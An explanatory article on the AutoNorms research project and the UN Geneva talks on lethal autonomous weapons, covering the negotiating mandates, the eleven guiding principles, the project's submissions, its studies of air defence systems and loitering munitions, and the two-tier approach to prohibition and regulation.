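# The AutoNorms project and the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons

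## What AutoNorms is and how the Geneva talks work

AutoNorms was a research project on autonomous weapons and the norms that govern the use of force. Ingvild Bode, a scholar of international politics, led it from the Center for War Studies at the University of Southern Denmark between 2020 and 2025. Autonomous weapons are weapons that, once activated, select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. States have discussed them at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. Members of AutoNorms followed the talks as observers, wrote to the chair of the expert group in 2021, spoke with diplomats outside the formal sessions and published studies of weapons already in service.

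The AutoNorms team attends the UN talks partly as a research method and partly for access. *Weaponised artificial intelligence and use of force norms* (Bode, 2020) lists participant observation, in which researchers sit in on the activity they study, as one of the project's five methods, along with interviews, a database of weapons, analysis of images and surveys of public attitudes. Much of what armed forces do with these weapons is secret, and *How AI is reshaping the rules of war* (Ruigrok, 2026) reports that the team gradually gained trust through conversations on the sidelines of UN meetings. That got them into closed expert meetings under the Chatham House rule, where officials and company representatives speak more freely because nobody may attribute their words to them.

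Bode also wanted to influence policy, so the project's account of the talks comes from people who had a view on what the outcome should be. She has given evidence to parliamentary and UN inquiries, and she told Ruigrok that she still hopes for binding international law on military AI.

### The project and its people

The project's full title was "Transforming Norms Research through Practices: Weaponised Artificial Intelligence, Norms, and Order". The European Research Council (ERC), the EU's funding body for basic research, paid for it with a Starting Grant of €1,499,759. According to the University of Southern Denmark, it ran from August 2020 to July 2025. Bode earned her doctorate at Tübingen in 2013, then worked at the United Nations University in Tokyo and the University of Kent before moving to Denmark with the grant.

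She planned for a team of four permanent members to follow China, Japan, Russia and the United States. She chose those countries because they had invested most in AI weapons or had the most developed AI and robotics industries, and so seemed most likely to shape any norms that emerged. The team's 2021 letter to the chair, *Written Contribution by the AutoNorms Project*, lists five names: Guangyu Qiao-Franco, Ingvild Bode, Hendrik Huelss, Anna Nadibaidze and Tom Watts.

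Not everything these five wrote came from AutoNorms. Watts was at Royal Holloway, University of London, by May 2023, and Qiao-Franco was at Radboud University in the Netherlands by October. Bode also ran a separate project on autonomous weapons and norms from February 2018 to July 2021, with a grant from the Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust, a British foundation. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) acknowledges funding from both the trust and the EU. The Center for War Studies published the report in collaboration with Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for limits on weapons.

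Two projects continued the work of AutoNorms. AutoPractices, at the Center for War Studies, ran from June 2024 to December 2025, again with ERC money, and aimed to turn the findings into practical guidance on designing such systems, training people for them and using them. HuMach, which has Danish research council funding, began in August 2025 and runs to July 2028. Anything Bode said in Geneva in 2026 came after the AutoNorms grant had ended.

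### How a practice becomes a norm

The project uses "norm" to mean a standard of appropriate behaviour, which need not be law or morally good. Bode gave Ruigrok the example of slavery, which people once treated as normal. Scholars of international relations have mostly looked for new norms in public forums, where governments state positions and negotiate texts. Bode argues that norms also grow from below, out of practices, which she defines as "patterned ways of doing things in different social contexts". Armed forces used landmines for decades before diplomats wrote a convention about them, which left plenty of time for ideas of what was normal to settle.

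Air defence is an example of how practice can set a norm. Bode and Huelss (2022) point out in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* that some air defence systems have had autonomous features for decades. Designers decide how much the software does, such as analysing incoming data and recommending a target, and armed forces train operators around that design. The operator answers yes or no to the recommendation, sometimes with as little as ten seconds to decide, which Bode considers hardly enough to check the target independently. Crews repeat this routine until it seems normal and sets an expectation about how much human control is enough, although no government has defended that amount in a debate or signed a text about it.

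By the time diplomats try to define human control (roughly, people's ability to understand, judge and stop a weapon's use of force), relevant practices already exist. The Asser Institute's *DILEMA Lecture by Dr Ingvild Bode* (2021), a notice for a lecture Bode gave that November, describes states in Geneva debating whether to codify "meaningful" human control as a new norm when weapons in use already had autonomous features.

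Besides military routine, the project followed three other settings. The first was the diplomatic debate. The second was civilian technology that armies can borrow, along with resistance to that borrowing, such as the protest by Google employees against the company's work on the Pentagon's Project Maven. The third was popular imagination, since films and news pictures of killer robots affect what people find acceptable. On this view, a speech in Geneva is also a practice, so a researcher who addresses diplomats there contributes a little to what she studies.

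AutoNorms' main finding, according to the EU's research database, CORDIS, is that an emerging norm accepts "a diminished, reduced form of human control" as normal. The team could not watch military exercises, least of all in Russia or China, so it inferred how militaries use their weapons from manufacturers' brochures, press releases, interviews, comparable civilian systems and private conversations. It found more evidence on air defence systems whose crews had shot down their own side's aircraft, because those accidents led more people to talk and produced more reports. The evidence is thus probably better for older systems with a history of public failure than for new ones with none.

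The hardest thing to document is whether people consider a common practice right. An operator may have ten seconds to act because a missile arrives in twenty, and the officers who wrote the procedure may regard this as a regrettable exception. Besides repetition, one needs signs that people defend the routine, copy it, or no longer notice it. Bode wrote in 2020 that states already had more than 130 systems able to track targets autonomously. The project often used this figure, but it also needs careful interpretation because tracking a target is not the same as deciding to attack it.

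If the theory is right, designers and armed forces that adopt better routines would create a better norm, with or without a treaty. AutoPractices rested on that idea, which also explains why Bode could keep working on human control while the diplomacy moved slowly.

### The convention, the expert group and the consensus rule

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Protocol III, for instance, covers incendiary weapons, and Amended Protocol II covers mines and booby traps. States can add a protocol when a new weapon worries them, and in 2022 eight states, including Argentina, Nigeria and the Philippines, submitted a paper on a Protocol VI for autonomous weapons. The parties meet every year. About every five years they hold a Review Conference, which can change the expert group's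 mandate or open treaty negotiations.

That group is the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on what the UN calls lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). It is open to every CCW state, and it uses the word "experts" loosely. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2019) listed mostly ambassadors, embassy staff, military officers and government lawyers as participants in that year's sessions.

Under the consensus rule, decisions are made without a vote and pass only if no state party objects. If any delegation rejects a text the chair proposes, the chair can soften the wording, drop the disputed paragraph or give up on agreement. In 2021 Russia, joined in particular by India and Cuba, opposed most of the group's draft report. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the Belgian chair had no choice but to turn the draft into a summary under his sole responsibility. Such a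 summary is the chair's own account of the discussion and does not commit any government. The Review Conference that December therefore had little of substance to build on beyond a proposal for a new mandate.

The group can do only what the parties mandate. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the mandates back to 2013, when the parties asked their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts. UNODA's session pages give the wording of the later mandates.

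| Decision | Meetings | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 2013, annual meeting | Informal expert meetings from 2014 | Discuss questions about the emerging technology |
| 2016, Fifth Review Conference | GGE from 2017 | Continue the discussion in a formal group |
| 2021, Sixth Review Conference | GGE in 2022 | "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2022, annual meeting | GGE in 2023 | "intensify the consideration of proposals" and elaborate measures |
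| 2023, annual meeting | GGE from 2024 to 2026 | Formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument" |

The verbs get stronger down the table, but none of them is "negotiate". The 2023 mandate adds the phrase "without prejudging its nature", which leaves open whether the elements end up in a legally binding treaty or a political declaration. Article 36's *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the ‘rolling text’* (2025) is explicit that states lacked a mandate to negotiate a legal instrument. They instead discussed the rolling text, the chair's draft of possible elements, which he revised as the talks went on. The pace was slow by design, with ten days of formal meetings a year in 2022, 2023, 2025 and 2026. States hoped to finish in 2025, and Varella's *Time to Safeguard Humanity from Automated Harm* (2025) gives the final deadline as the Seventh Review Conference in 2026.

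### What academics can do in the room

Researchers attend as observers, and other institutions have used that status in several ways. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy took the floor on 5 March 2024 and asked the group to stay grounded in technological realities (GCSP 2024). An Oxford institute held a panel on the law of armed conflict during the May 2023 session, and the speakers listed in ELAC (2023) came from five delegations, including the United Kingdom and the State of Palestine. In March 2026 a team from the University of Halle watched the talks and used a questionnaire to record national positions, according to ACGO's *Geneva* (2026). Observers can also submit papers, and for 2026 UNODA lists one from a private association in the same numbered series as those of Egypt and Türkiye.

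Academics can also attend as part of a government delegation or a campaigning group. In 2019 the Dutch delegation included advisers from two Dutch universities, and one researcher was listed twice, once for a campaigning group and once for Tampere University in Finland. The role matters because an adviser to a delegation can help shape a government's position from inside.

Only a state party can block consensus, so a researcher attending as an observer has an effect only if a government takes up their argument. Observers' access also depends on governments. At the annual CCW meeting in November 2024, Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if non-governmental bodies spoke once each, informally, after states had finished their discussion. Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, reports that Austria, Germany, Japan, the United States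 and others refused. Austria argued that the existing rules were clearly meant to give observers an active part. After hours of closed consultations the states still disagreed, and the whole meeting went ahead informally. Even Russia's version would have let academics watch and submit papers. Human Rights Watch complained at the same meeting that the GGE's informal consultations that year had already separated observers from states.

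### The dated record

Ruigrok writes that Bode's team attends UN meetings as observers and that Bode regularly intervenes in them, but gives no dates. There is less dated evidence of this participation than these general statements suggest.

The 2019 list of participants includes more than twenty universities and institutes under "Other Entities". The University of Southern Denmark is not among them, but AutoNorms did not yet exist. AutoNorms' first dated contact with the GGE is its written contribution of 2021. UNODA's session page does not list it among that year's contributions. The non-state contributions listed there are from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the International Committee of the Red Cross and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control.

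For 2023, UNODA lists a webinar on human control on 7 March and four side events between 16 and 18 May. The organisers included UNODA, the Oxford institute, several governments, Stop Killer Robots and a Cambridge research centre. No entry mentions AutoNorms. Also in May, Bode and Watts published their report on loitering munitions, which are expendable aircraft that wait over an area before they strike. They and Laura Bruun spoke at a launch event in December. The Royal Holloway entry for the launch (Watts, Bode and Bruun, 2023, *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*) gives neither a place nor a link to the UN, so the launch does not count as a GGE side event.

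In 2025, the project's last year, UNODA lists two side events in March and four in September, again without mentioning AutoNorms. The organisers include SIPRI, the UN's own disarmament bodies and a group called INHR. The 2026 programme does not mention AutoNorms either. These programmes often name an organiser but leave out some or all of the panellists, and they do not record who sat in the audience or spoke from the floor. They therefore show little more than that AutoNorms was not a named host of the events listed for those years.

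Bode's most clearly dated appearance in Geneva was on 16 June 2026, when she spoke at informal exchanges on AI in the military domain. These were part of a different UN process, with a broader subject than autonomous weapons. Her notes in *The Life Cycle of AI in the Military Domain (Part 2)* (Bode, 2026) give her affiliation as the Center for War Studies and discuss human agency, which she called an under-recognised dimension of human judgment and control.

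## Written submissions and the critique of the guiding principles

AutoNorms made written submissions to the UN in 2021 and 2025. The first went to that year's chair of the GGE, the Belgian ambassador Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve. The second went to the UN Secretary-General and dealt with military AI other than lethal autonomous weapons.

The library catalogue entry for the first submission, a letter from Qiao-Franco and colleagues, gives bibliographic details but no full text. The letter is missing from the list UNODA published and from *Documents from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, a list kept by Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks. The UNODA list was incomplete, since it lacks comments from China, the European Union and Kazakhstan that appear in Reaching Critical Will's list. The letter's absence from the UNODA list therefore does not show that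 the chair never received it. What the five authors asked for, and why, remains unknown.

One of them, Anna Nadibaidze, published "Can the UN GGE Go Beyond the Eleven Guiding Principles on LAWS?" on the AutoNorms blog on 23 August 2021, ten days after the year's first session ended. Her answer is not clear from the title, and CORDIS's *Transforming Norms Research through Practices*, the EU's list of the project's publications, includes neither the post nor the letter. Diplomats and campaigners left a much fuller record of their own answers.

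### The eleven principles

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS adopts 2018 report*, the group reaffirmed in 2018 that international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) applies to autonomous weapons, and that people must keep responsibility for decisions to use them. It finished a list of ten "possible guiding principles" at the end of that year and added an eleventh, on human-machine interaction, in 2019. The CCW states adopted all eleven that November. The principles are not binding, and their opening paragraph describes them as "without prejudice to the result of future discussions".

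Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019), by Richard Moyes, goes through the principles one at a time. Moyes saw some use in about half of them.

| Principle | Content | Verdict of Article 36 |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Humanitarian law applies fully to all weapons systems | Adds nothing in itself |
| (b) | People keep responsibility for using weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines | Useful, though it should be obvious |
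| (c) | Human-machine interaction should ensure lawful use; its quality and extent depend on the context and the weapon | Useful, but gives little guidance |
| (d) | States must ensure accountability, including through a responsible human chain of command | Awkward wording, some use |
| (e) | States must check whether international law would prohibit a new weapon | Repeats an existing treaty duty |
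| (f) | States should consider hacking, theft by terrorists and proliferation | Could apply to any weapon |
| (g) | Risk assessment belongs in design, testing and deployment | May open some productive space |
| (h) | States should consider using the technology to uphold compliance with the law | Avoids the problem it is meant to solve |
| (i) | Policy measures should not treat the technology as human | Probably a useful reminder |
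| (j) | Policy measures should not hamper peaceful technology | Anxiety out of step with reality |
| (k) | The CCW offers an appropriate framework | An appropriate framework may not be the appropriate forum |

Principle (c) matters most for the dispute over human control, and it sets no minimum level of interaction. Interaction "may take various forms" and may happen at "various stages of the life cycle of a weapon". This covers both an officer who checks every target and engineers who fix the weapon's target profiles years before a war and have no further contact with it. The principle does tie interaction to lawful use, and under it states should consider the operational context. But Moyes pointed out that "context" could mean one particular attack or something as broad as use at sea. He called the paragraph "a placeholder for more substantial work elsewhere".

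Bode (2025) gave a more favourable reading in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, writing that the principles draw attention to a "requisite quality" of interaction. The phrase at least implies that some interaction is not good enough. But a government could still defend the air defence operator's ten seconds under principle (c) by citing the speed of incoming missiles as the operational context.

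Principles (b) and (d) keep responsibility with people. Moyes agreed with that, and even criticised fellow campaigners for talking as if a machine could fail to obey the law, when only people have legal duties. He worried about commanders who are formally accountable for what a weapon did but not reasonably responsible for it. For example, an army might authorise a commander to release a weapon that searches a large area for many hours. If the weapon destroyed a bus, the commander would be accountable through the chain of command, despite knowing nothing about the bus and having no way to intervene. This arrangement would satisfy both principles. Moyes saw a risk that armed forces would get used to such arrangements as they adopted the technology, and would spread responsibility so thinly that nobody held it. Bode's theory that standards grow out of military practice raises a similar concern.

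Principle (a) states that humanitarian law applies, which, according to Moyes, no state in Geneva had disputed. States disagreed about what the law requires of the person using the weapon, and the principle does not address that. Moyes also objected that the text never mentions human rights law, which is fundamental when people use weapons outside the conduct of hostilities, as police do.

Moyes's attack on principle (h) is less convincing. He argued that people do not need new technology to comply with the law, because they can always comply by calling off an attack. But a commander who is going to carry out a lawful attack anyway may harm fewer civilians with a more accurate weapon. Moyes conceded that this is technically reasonable as a claim about lower risk when the new weapon is compared with an established one.

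### Building on the principles

France and Germany wanted to build on the principles. In 2019 they had already presented the eleven principles as a political declaration of the Alliance for Multilateralism, which urged states to apply them worldwide and to work on "their further elaboration and expansion". Moyes noted that this let both governments argue they had delivered the political declaration they had said they would work for, although the content was the same.

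France and Germany's *Outline for a normative and operational framework on emerging technologies*, dated 27 September 2021, expands on the guiding principles almost one by one, attaching duties to them. Under principle (c), states would have to retain "appropriate/sufficient human control". People would have to be able to understand how the system works, evaluate its reliability, define its mission and take critical decisions over the use of force. Under principles (b) and (d), states would have to limit where and when the weapon could operate. The two governments also proposed a committee of technical experts within the CCW and a long set of national measures, such as operator training, reliability tests and investigations of alleged violations.

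They added a commitment not to develop or use fully autonomous lethal weapons that operate completely outside a human chain of command. France (2021) argued in a separate paper that such weapons would "fundamentally run contrary" to the principles, but that partially autonomous ones could bring important operational benefits.

The outline shows fairly well that states could develop a lot from the eleven principles, but also that they would have to add a lot to them. Principle (c) does not mention control, and principle (d) uses the word only in the phrase "command and control". The proposed ban is narrow because it covers weapons that nobody in an army's chain of command directs, and an army has little use for those. The duty to keep a way of switching the weapon off has an exception, "unless technically not feasible", which could excuse the designs that worry critics most.

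Many other states wanted the principles to lead to law. In 2020 the GGE's chair, Jānis Kārkliņš of Latvia, invited governments to write about how they would put the principles into practice. Bruun reports in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems* that the governments disagreed about the principles' status. Finland and France thought governments could start applying them nationally. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, thought the principles needed further work. Algeria called them "not an end in themselves" and preferred a treaty, according to Human Rights Watch's *Areas of Alignment* (2021). Sri Lanka (2021) told the GGE on 9 August that the principles were not meant to be the regulatory framework and were not sufficient as one.

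Moyes had read the text the same way in 2019, because its opening paragraph refers to the group's continued work. France and Germany could have accepted that reading too, since their outline elaborates on the principles. But they disagreed with Algeria and Sri Lanka about legal force. Under their outline, states would affirm principles and agree on national measures, and it does not call for a treaty.

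### How far the 2021 sessions got

The GGE met for 20 days between August and December 2021, more than in any earlier year. Pecsteen wanted to turn the earlier agreements into detailed recommendations for the Review Conference that December, and circulated a paper of proposals, which he revised as the talks went on. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, most delegations engaged with it thoughtfully in August, although a handful of states developing autonomous weapons would have preferred a report that only repeated the eleven principles. Moyes (2021) was optimistic in *CCW Group of Governmental Experts August 2021 meeting analysis*, writing that people had talked past each other in earlier years but that the shape of a policy was now clear: a combination of prohibitions and regulations covering a broad concept of autonomous weapons.

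The delegations could not agree on the details, and most of their disagreements were over points the principles had left vague. Bruun's *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems* describes the disputes issue by issue.

Austria, Brazil and the International Committee of the Red Cross argued that complying with humanitarian law requires value judgements that people cannot delegate to machines. France, Japan, Russia and the United States replied that the law does not explicitly require human involvement, and that delegating some tasks might improve compliance. Most delegations wanted to use the phrase "human control" for human-machine interaction, but Canada, Israel and the United States were among those who opposed it. Others proposed "judgement" or "involvement". Everyone agreed that responsibility mattered, but some delegations pointed out that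 "human responsibility" is not a legal term.

Delegations also disagreed about subjects that the principles do not cover. Several feared that targeting software would amplify social bias and make it harder to tell civilians from fighters. Russia and the United States thought it premature to put these concerns into the recommendations. India, Israel and Russia wanted the group to keep to "lethal" weapons, while the majority wanted to drop the word because a non-lethal system can also break the law. Pecsteen's paper used the French and German distinction between fully and partially autonomous weapons to separate what states should ban from what they should regulate. Several delegations doubted that anyone could regulate weapons by their degree of autonomy.

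In December, Pecsteen proposed that states record their progress in a political declaration. India, Turkey and the United States thought his draft went too far and wanted to keep to language from past consensus, such as the guiding principles, which were meant to guide further work. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland and Mexico replied that a declaration that only reflected the principles would not do justice to the work since 2019.

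The group agreed on only a few paragraphs, one of which recorded that "no consensus was reached" on conclusions and recommendations. The rest went into the chair's non-binding summary. Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work* lists the summary's possible elements of consensus. Under one of them, states would ensure that a human operator or commander exercises judgement over the operational context, including through constraints on the weapon and how people use it. This is more specific than principle (c). Stop Killer Robots complained in *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* (2021) that the group could not agree on a way forward even though a majority of states had called for treaty negotiations.

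The group eventually went beyond the principles on this point. By September 2026 its final report affirmed that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The wording combines two terms that delegations had treated as alternatives in 2021.

### The 2025 submission on decision support

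AutoNorms' *Submission pursuant to A/RES/79/239* discusses AI decision support systems, which are programs that help people decide on the use of force, for example by finding patterns in large volumes of data, predicting scenarios or recommending a course of action. A person still makes the decision and may carry it out with a weapon that has no autonomous functions. Such cases fall outside the GGE's subject.

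The team complained that UN discussions, including those of the GGE, had focused on "the tail-end of the targeting process", meaning autonomy and AI in the weapon itself. Problems can build up long before that stage. Suppose an analyst accepts a pattern that one program found, a second program ranks the people who fit it, and an officer approves the name at the top. The analyst and the officer have each made a small decision without anyone judging the whole case.

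This criticism is a little unfair to the GGE, because the group's mandate is about weapons. The General Assembly resolution that prompted the submission, adopted on 24 December 2024, also asked for views on military AI "with specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems". Answering that request properly meant writing about something else, so the submission is no sign that AutoNorms had lost interest in autonomous weapons. The criticism applies better to the UN as a whole, where governments had spent years discussing the weapons and far less time on the software that helps to choose their targets. The team found more discussion of that software at international summits on responsible military AI and at research institutes.

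The core of the submission is an account of how a person can remain in charge officially and still contribute very little. The team defines human agency as the capacity to do three things: understand a system and its effects in context, deliberate and decide in time, and act in a way that guarantees responsibility. When people work with software, agency is "distributed" between them. This can help, if the software gives people more opportunities to exercise agency. It can also go wrong in several ways:

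- Automation bias leads people to trust an output too much, even when they know that the system might malfunction.
- Anchoring bias, where people stay too close to the first suggestion they see, can have a similar effect.
- Speed makes both biases worse, because people under pressure have less time to doubt.
- Systems that recommend actions narrow the choice. An officer who sees three proposed targets may never ask about a fourth, or whether to strike at all.
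- Several connected systems can leave people acting on particular outputs without much grasp of the overall result.

In the worst case the human role becomes a "box-checking" exercise, and the team argues that the support system is then comparable to an autonomous one. The law still holds people accountable, but they may feel less morally responsible for deaths. Commanders may also act on bad advice if developers trained the software on biased data or data from a different setting.

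All of this is plausible, but the team offers little evidence for it in the four-page submission. The team names no system, accident or experiment, and cites only four works, all by its own members, including a longer 2024 review of decision support systems. Nothing in the submission itself shows how often officers merely approve what the software suggests.

The team made three recommendations but did not ask for a treaty on decision support. First, it wanted the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, to focus its debate on decision support, and it asked states, companies and researchers to consider how their own practices shape what counts as acceptable human oversight. Second, it asked the same groups to map "problematic" practices as well as the "best" ones, from development through to review after use. This would be valuable, but it would be difficult because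 armed forces have obvious reasons to keep their bad routines secret. Third, it asked states to develop guidance and regulation with academics, civil society and international organisations, and to supplement top-down rules with operational standards developed from the bottom up.

The submission shares some vocabulary with the GGE's principles and with Bode's reading of them. The team writes of a "requisite quality" of human oversight and agency, but applies the idea to the whole process of deciding on force, while principle (c) covers the life cycle of a weapon. The team's definition of agency gives governments more guidance than the word "interaction" does, though it does not specify how much understanding or how many seconds would be enough.

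The comparison with the 2021 letter is much more limited because it relies on a catalogue entry. Four of the five authors are the same, with Qiaochu Zhang replacing Tom Watts, and the addressee changed from the GGE's chair to the Secretary-General. The entry doesn't show whether the team had already raised decision support or asked for a treaty in 2021.

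## Studies of weapons in use and the two-tier approach

Two earlier studies by Bode and Tom Watts, one on air defence systems (2021) and one on loitering munitions (2023), name many weapons and accidents, whereas the 2025 submission named none. Both studies had the same two funders and appeared under Bode's and Watts's own names. According to Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to a UK parliamentary committee, Watts held a research post on AutoNorms from September 2020 to September 2022, and so had left the project before the second study came out.

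### Air defence systems

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, examined 28 air defence systems that at least sixty states have operated. Eleven are short-range systems that form the last line of defence for a ship or base, eleven protect a wider area, and six intercept ballistic missiles. They published the study with Drone Wars UK, a British organisation that tracks the development of armed drones. Whereas SIPRI and others had counted autonomous functions across hundreds of weapons, Bode and Watts described each system in prose, including how upgrades had changed the operator's job. They published these entries separately in *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2021).

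Their sources were manufacturers' marketing, defence ministries' fact sheets, think-tank reports, the press and existing databases. These sources contain no direct measure of human control, so the authors used two indirect measures: the time a system takes in automatic mode between detecting a target and engaging it, and the number of targets it can handle at once. For several short-range systems, including the Goalkeeper and the Pantsir-S1, the reported time is about six seconds. The Russian S-400 reportedly takes nine or ten seconds and can engage up to 36 targets at once.

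These figures describe what the machine can do, but a crew may use it differently. Most air defence systems also have a manual mode, in which the operator authorises each launch. Outsiders rarely know which mode a crew uses or its rules of engagement (the orders on when it may fire). Manufacturers use the word "autonomous" loosely, sometimes meaning only that a launcher can work apart from the rest of its network, and they have little reason to publicise failed tests. Bode and Watts asked readers to treat the entries as indicative.

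The researchers studied five failures to find out what operators do in practice. Three involved airliners, and two were friendly-fire incidents with the American Patriot system in Iraq in 2003. Such accidents are better documented than routine use, but we can't infer from five failures how often crews exercise control well.

The oldest case is Iran Air Flight 655, which the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down on 3 July 1988, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis system showed the airliner climbing, but the crew told the captain that it was descending. The captain also did not know that Aegis had automatically changed the flight's track number and that the old number now belonged to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Four minutes passed between the first radar contact and the decision to fire. A nearby frigate, the *Sides*, had the same radar data but no Aegis system, and its captain held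 fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a combat aircraft.

The Pentagon's investigators found that Aegis had performed as designed. Other analysts have called the incident a case of "under-trust", because the crew misread or overlooked correct information. Bode and Watts attribute the failure to how people and machine worked together. They argue that as software took over more tasks, operators moved from active control to passive supervision. For most of a shift an operator has little to do, and then has seconds to catch a mistake in a system too complex to follow in real time.

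### Three conditions for control

Bode and Watts divide human control into three elements: the design of the weapon, the limits on where and when people use it, and the interaction between operator and machine during an attack. They consider the interaction decisive, and they set three conditions for it:

- **Understanding the system.** The operator knows how it chooses targets and where it tends to go wrong, for instance in classifying aircraft.
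- **Understanding the situation.** The operator knows enough about what is happening around the weapon, such as which civilian flights are in the area.
- **Being able to question the output.** The operator can examine the machine's choice of target and does not simply trust it.

The operator should also be able to abort an attack, but that alone is not enough. Bode and Watts use a five-level scale of human control based on the work of the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At the highest level, people deliberate about each target before attacking. At the lowest, the weapon selects and attacks targets without human involvement. The second-lowest level is a time-restricted veto, where the system fires unless somebody stops it. At the level above that, a person has to approve the attack. Bode and Watts found that this approval can turn into a veto in practice when the system works at machine speed.

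Suppose an operator has eight seconds to veto a launch, and the screen labels the target an incoming cruise missile. An operator who doesn't know that the software sometimes mistakes airliners for missiles has no reason to doubt the label. Without a link to civilian air traffic control, the operator can't see that a passenger flight is due on that route. Even a suspicious operator would need more than eight seconds to compare the target's speed and altitude with those of an airliner, look for a transponder signal and perhaps call a superior. The operator fails all three conditions even though the veto button works.

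Something similar happened near Tehran on 8 January 2020, when an Iranian crew with a Tor-M1 system shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing 176 people. According to an Iranian commander, the crew had received warnings of cruise missiles and mistook the airliner for one. It apparently lacked a full picture of the air traffic, could not reach its superiors and had about ten seconds to interpret the data. The parallel is imperfect, because the commander described a crew that fired a missile, not one that failed to stop an automatic launch.

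Bode and Watts wanted states to write the three conditions into international law as hard limits. The conditions would be difficult to apply because Bode and Watts give no minimum time or level of knowledge. A strict reading could rule out automatic mode against a fast anti-ship missile, which may leave the crew only six seconds.

### Loitering munitions

Unlike air defence systems, which guard a place, loitering munitions search for targets. For *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts compiled a second catalogue, of 24 loitering munitions from companies in ten states. Eight are Israeli and four are American. The full entries are in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode 2023). Bode and Watts again relied on public sources, and added case studies of the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine.

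The earliest loitering munitions targeted radars. Of the 24 loitering munitions in the catalogue, 14 can target people, and manufacturers advertise 18 for use in populated areas. The models meant for use against people or armour have ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres and stay in the air for between 15 minutes and six hours, so a street that was empty at launch may be full of people by the time the weapon finds a match.

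Most manufacturers say that a person authorises every strike, and the authors accept that this is the current standard. They worry about weapons with a dormant ability to attack without approval. Their main example is the Kargu-2, a small Turkish munition. In 2021 a UN panel on Libya suggested that forces there had used it autonomously in 2020. The manufacturer, STM, replied that an operator carries out every part of its missions, but it had earlier advertised the weapon with "both autonomous and manual modes". The public evidence doesn't settle what happened in Libya.

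This reliance on manufacturers is the study's biggest limitation, because a company may exaggerate a weapon's autonomy to a buyer and play it down when the UN asks. The study also leaves out the Iranian Shahed-136, which Russia has used widely in Ukraine, because data on its autonomous functions were poor and its classification was uncertain. The catalogue is therefore better evidence of which weapons companies offer than of how soldiers use them.

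Bode and Watts's comparison of loitering munitions to inaccurate explosive weapons is weaker than the study's other arguments. They base it on the fact that nobody knows at launch where, within a radius of up to 50 kilometres, the warhead will land. But if an operator chooses the target on a video feed, that uncertainty is gone before the strike. The comparison works much better for munitions that attack without an operator's approval.

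### From the studies to Geneva

Both studies contain recommendations for the diplomats at the GGE. Richard Moyes of Article 36 read drafts of both. Neil Davison, who had co-written a 2020 study of human control for SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), read a draft of the second. People working on proposals for regulation therefore knew the findings early, although the findings may not have changed any proposal. The 2023 report includes a photograph of the GGE in session in July 2022, credited to Bode, which suggests she attended.

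A side event in Geneva on 17 May 2023 covered unpredictability in autonomous weapons, the subject of the new report. UNODA lists the organisers as Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Switzerland and WILPF UK, a women's peace organisation, but lists no speakers, and it is not known whether Bode or Watts spoke there. The report may not have been out yet. Its cover is dated May, but Royal Holloway lists the publication date as 7 June.

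The Center for War Studies' *Loitering Munitions Unpredictability*, a summary on the university's website, urges participants in the GGE to adopt binding rules. It calls on states to keep direct human assessment of each targeting decision, limit how long and how far the weapons can search, and keep machine learning out of targeting. It also calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and more openness about how operators train and work.

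In a June 2023 post on the ICRC's blog, Bode and Watts argued for a treaty. They wrote that weapons were spreading much faster than the talks were moving, with nearly 24 states producing loitering munitions by mid-2022, compared with fewer than ten in 2017. They also objected that people in the debate often treated existing weapons as examples of "best practices", since current practice can equally show what states should prohibit. The GGE's final report that May had disappointed many participants, but Bode and Watts thought the discussions had been substantive and that states were converging on a two-tier approach.

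### What the two tiers would cover

The two-tier approach would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The ICRC proposed an influential version in May 2021. It recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and also those that apply force to people. For all others, it recommended effective human supervision and limits on targets, duration, area, scale and the situations in which forces may use them.

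Support for the two-tier approach grew from 2022. That July, France, Germany and five other European states submitted a two-tier proposal to the GGE. In 2023 the United States and six allies submitted draft articles that also combined prohibitions with other measures, though they based the prohibitions on existing humanitarian law. Governments could agree on two tiers but still disagree about which weapons to prohibit.

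| Proposal | Prohibit | Regulate |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC, 2021 | Unpredictable weapons; weapons used against people | Targets, duration, area, scale, situations of use and supervision |
| France and Germany, 2021 | Lethal weapons completely outside a human chain of command | Weapons with partial autonomy, through human control and limits on time and place |
| Bode and Watts, 2023 | Lethal weapons "that can be operated without human control" | Autonomy in other weapons, to keep force predictable and understandable |
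| Rolling text, December 2025 | Weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, or whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as it requires | Human judgement and control, including limits on targets, time, area and number of attacks |

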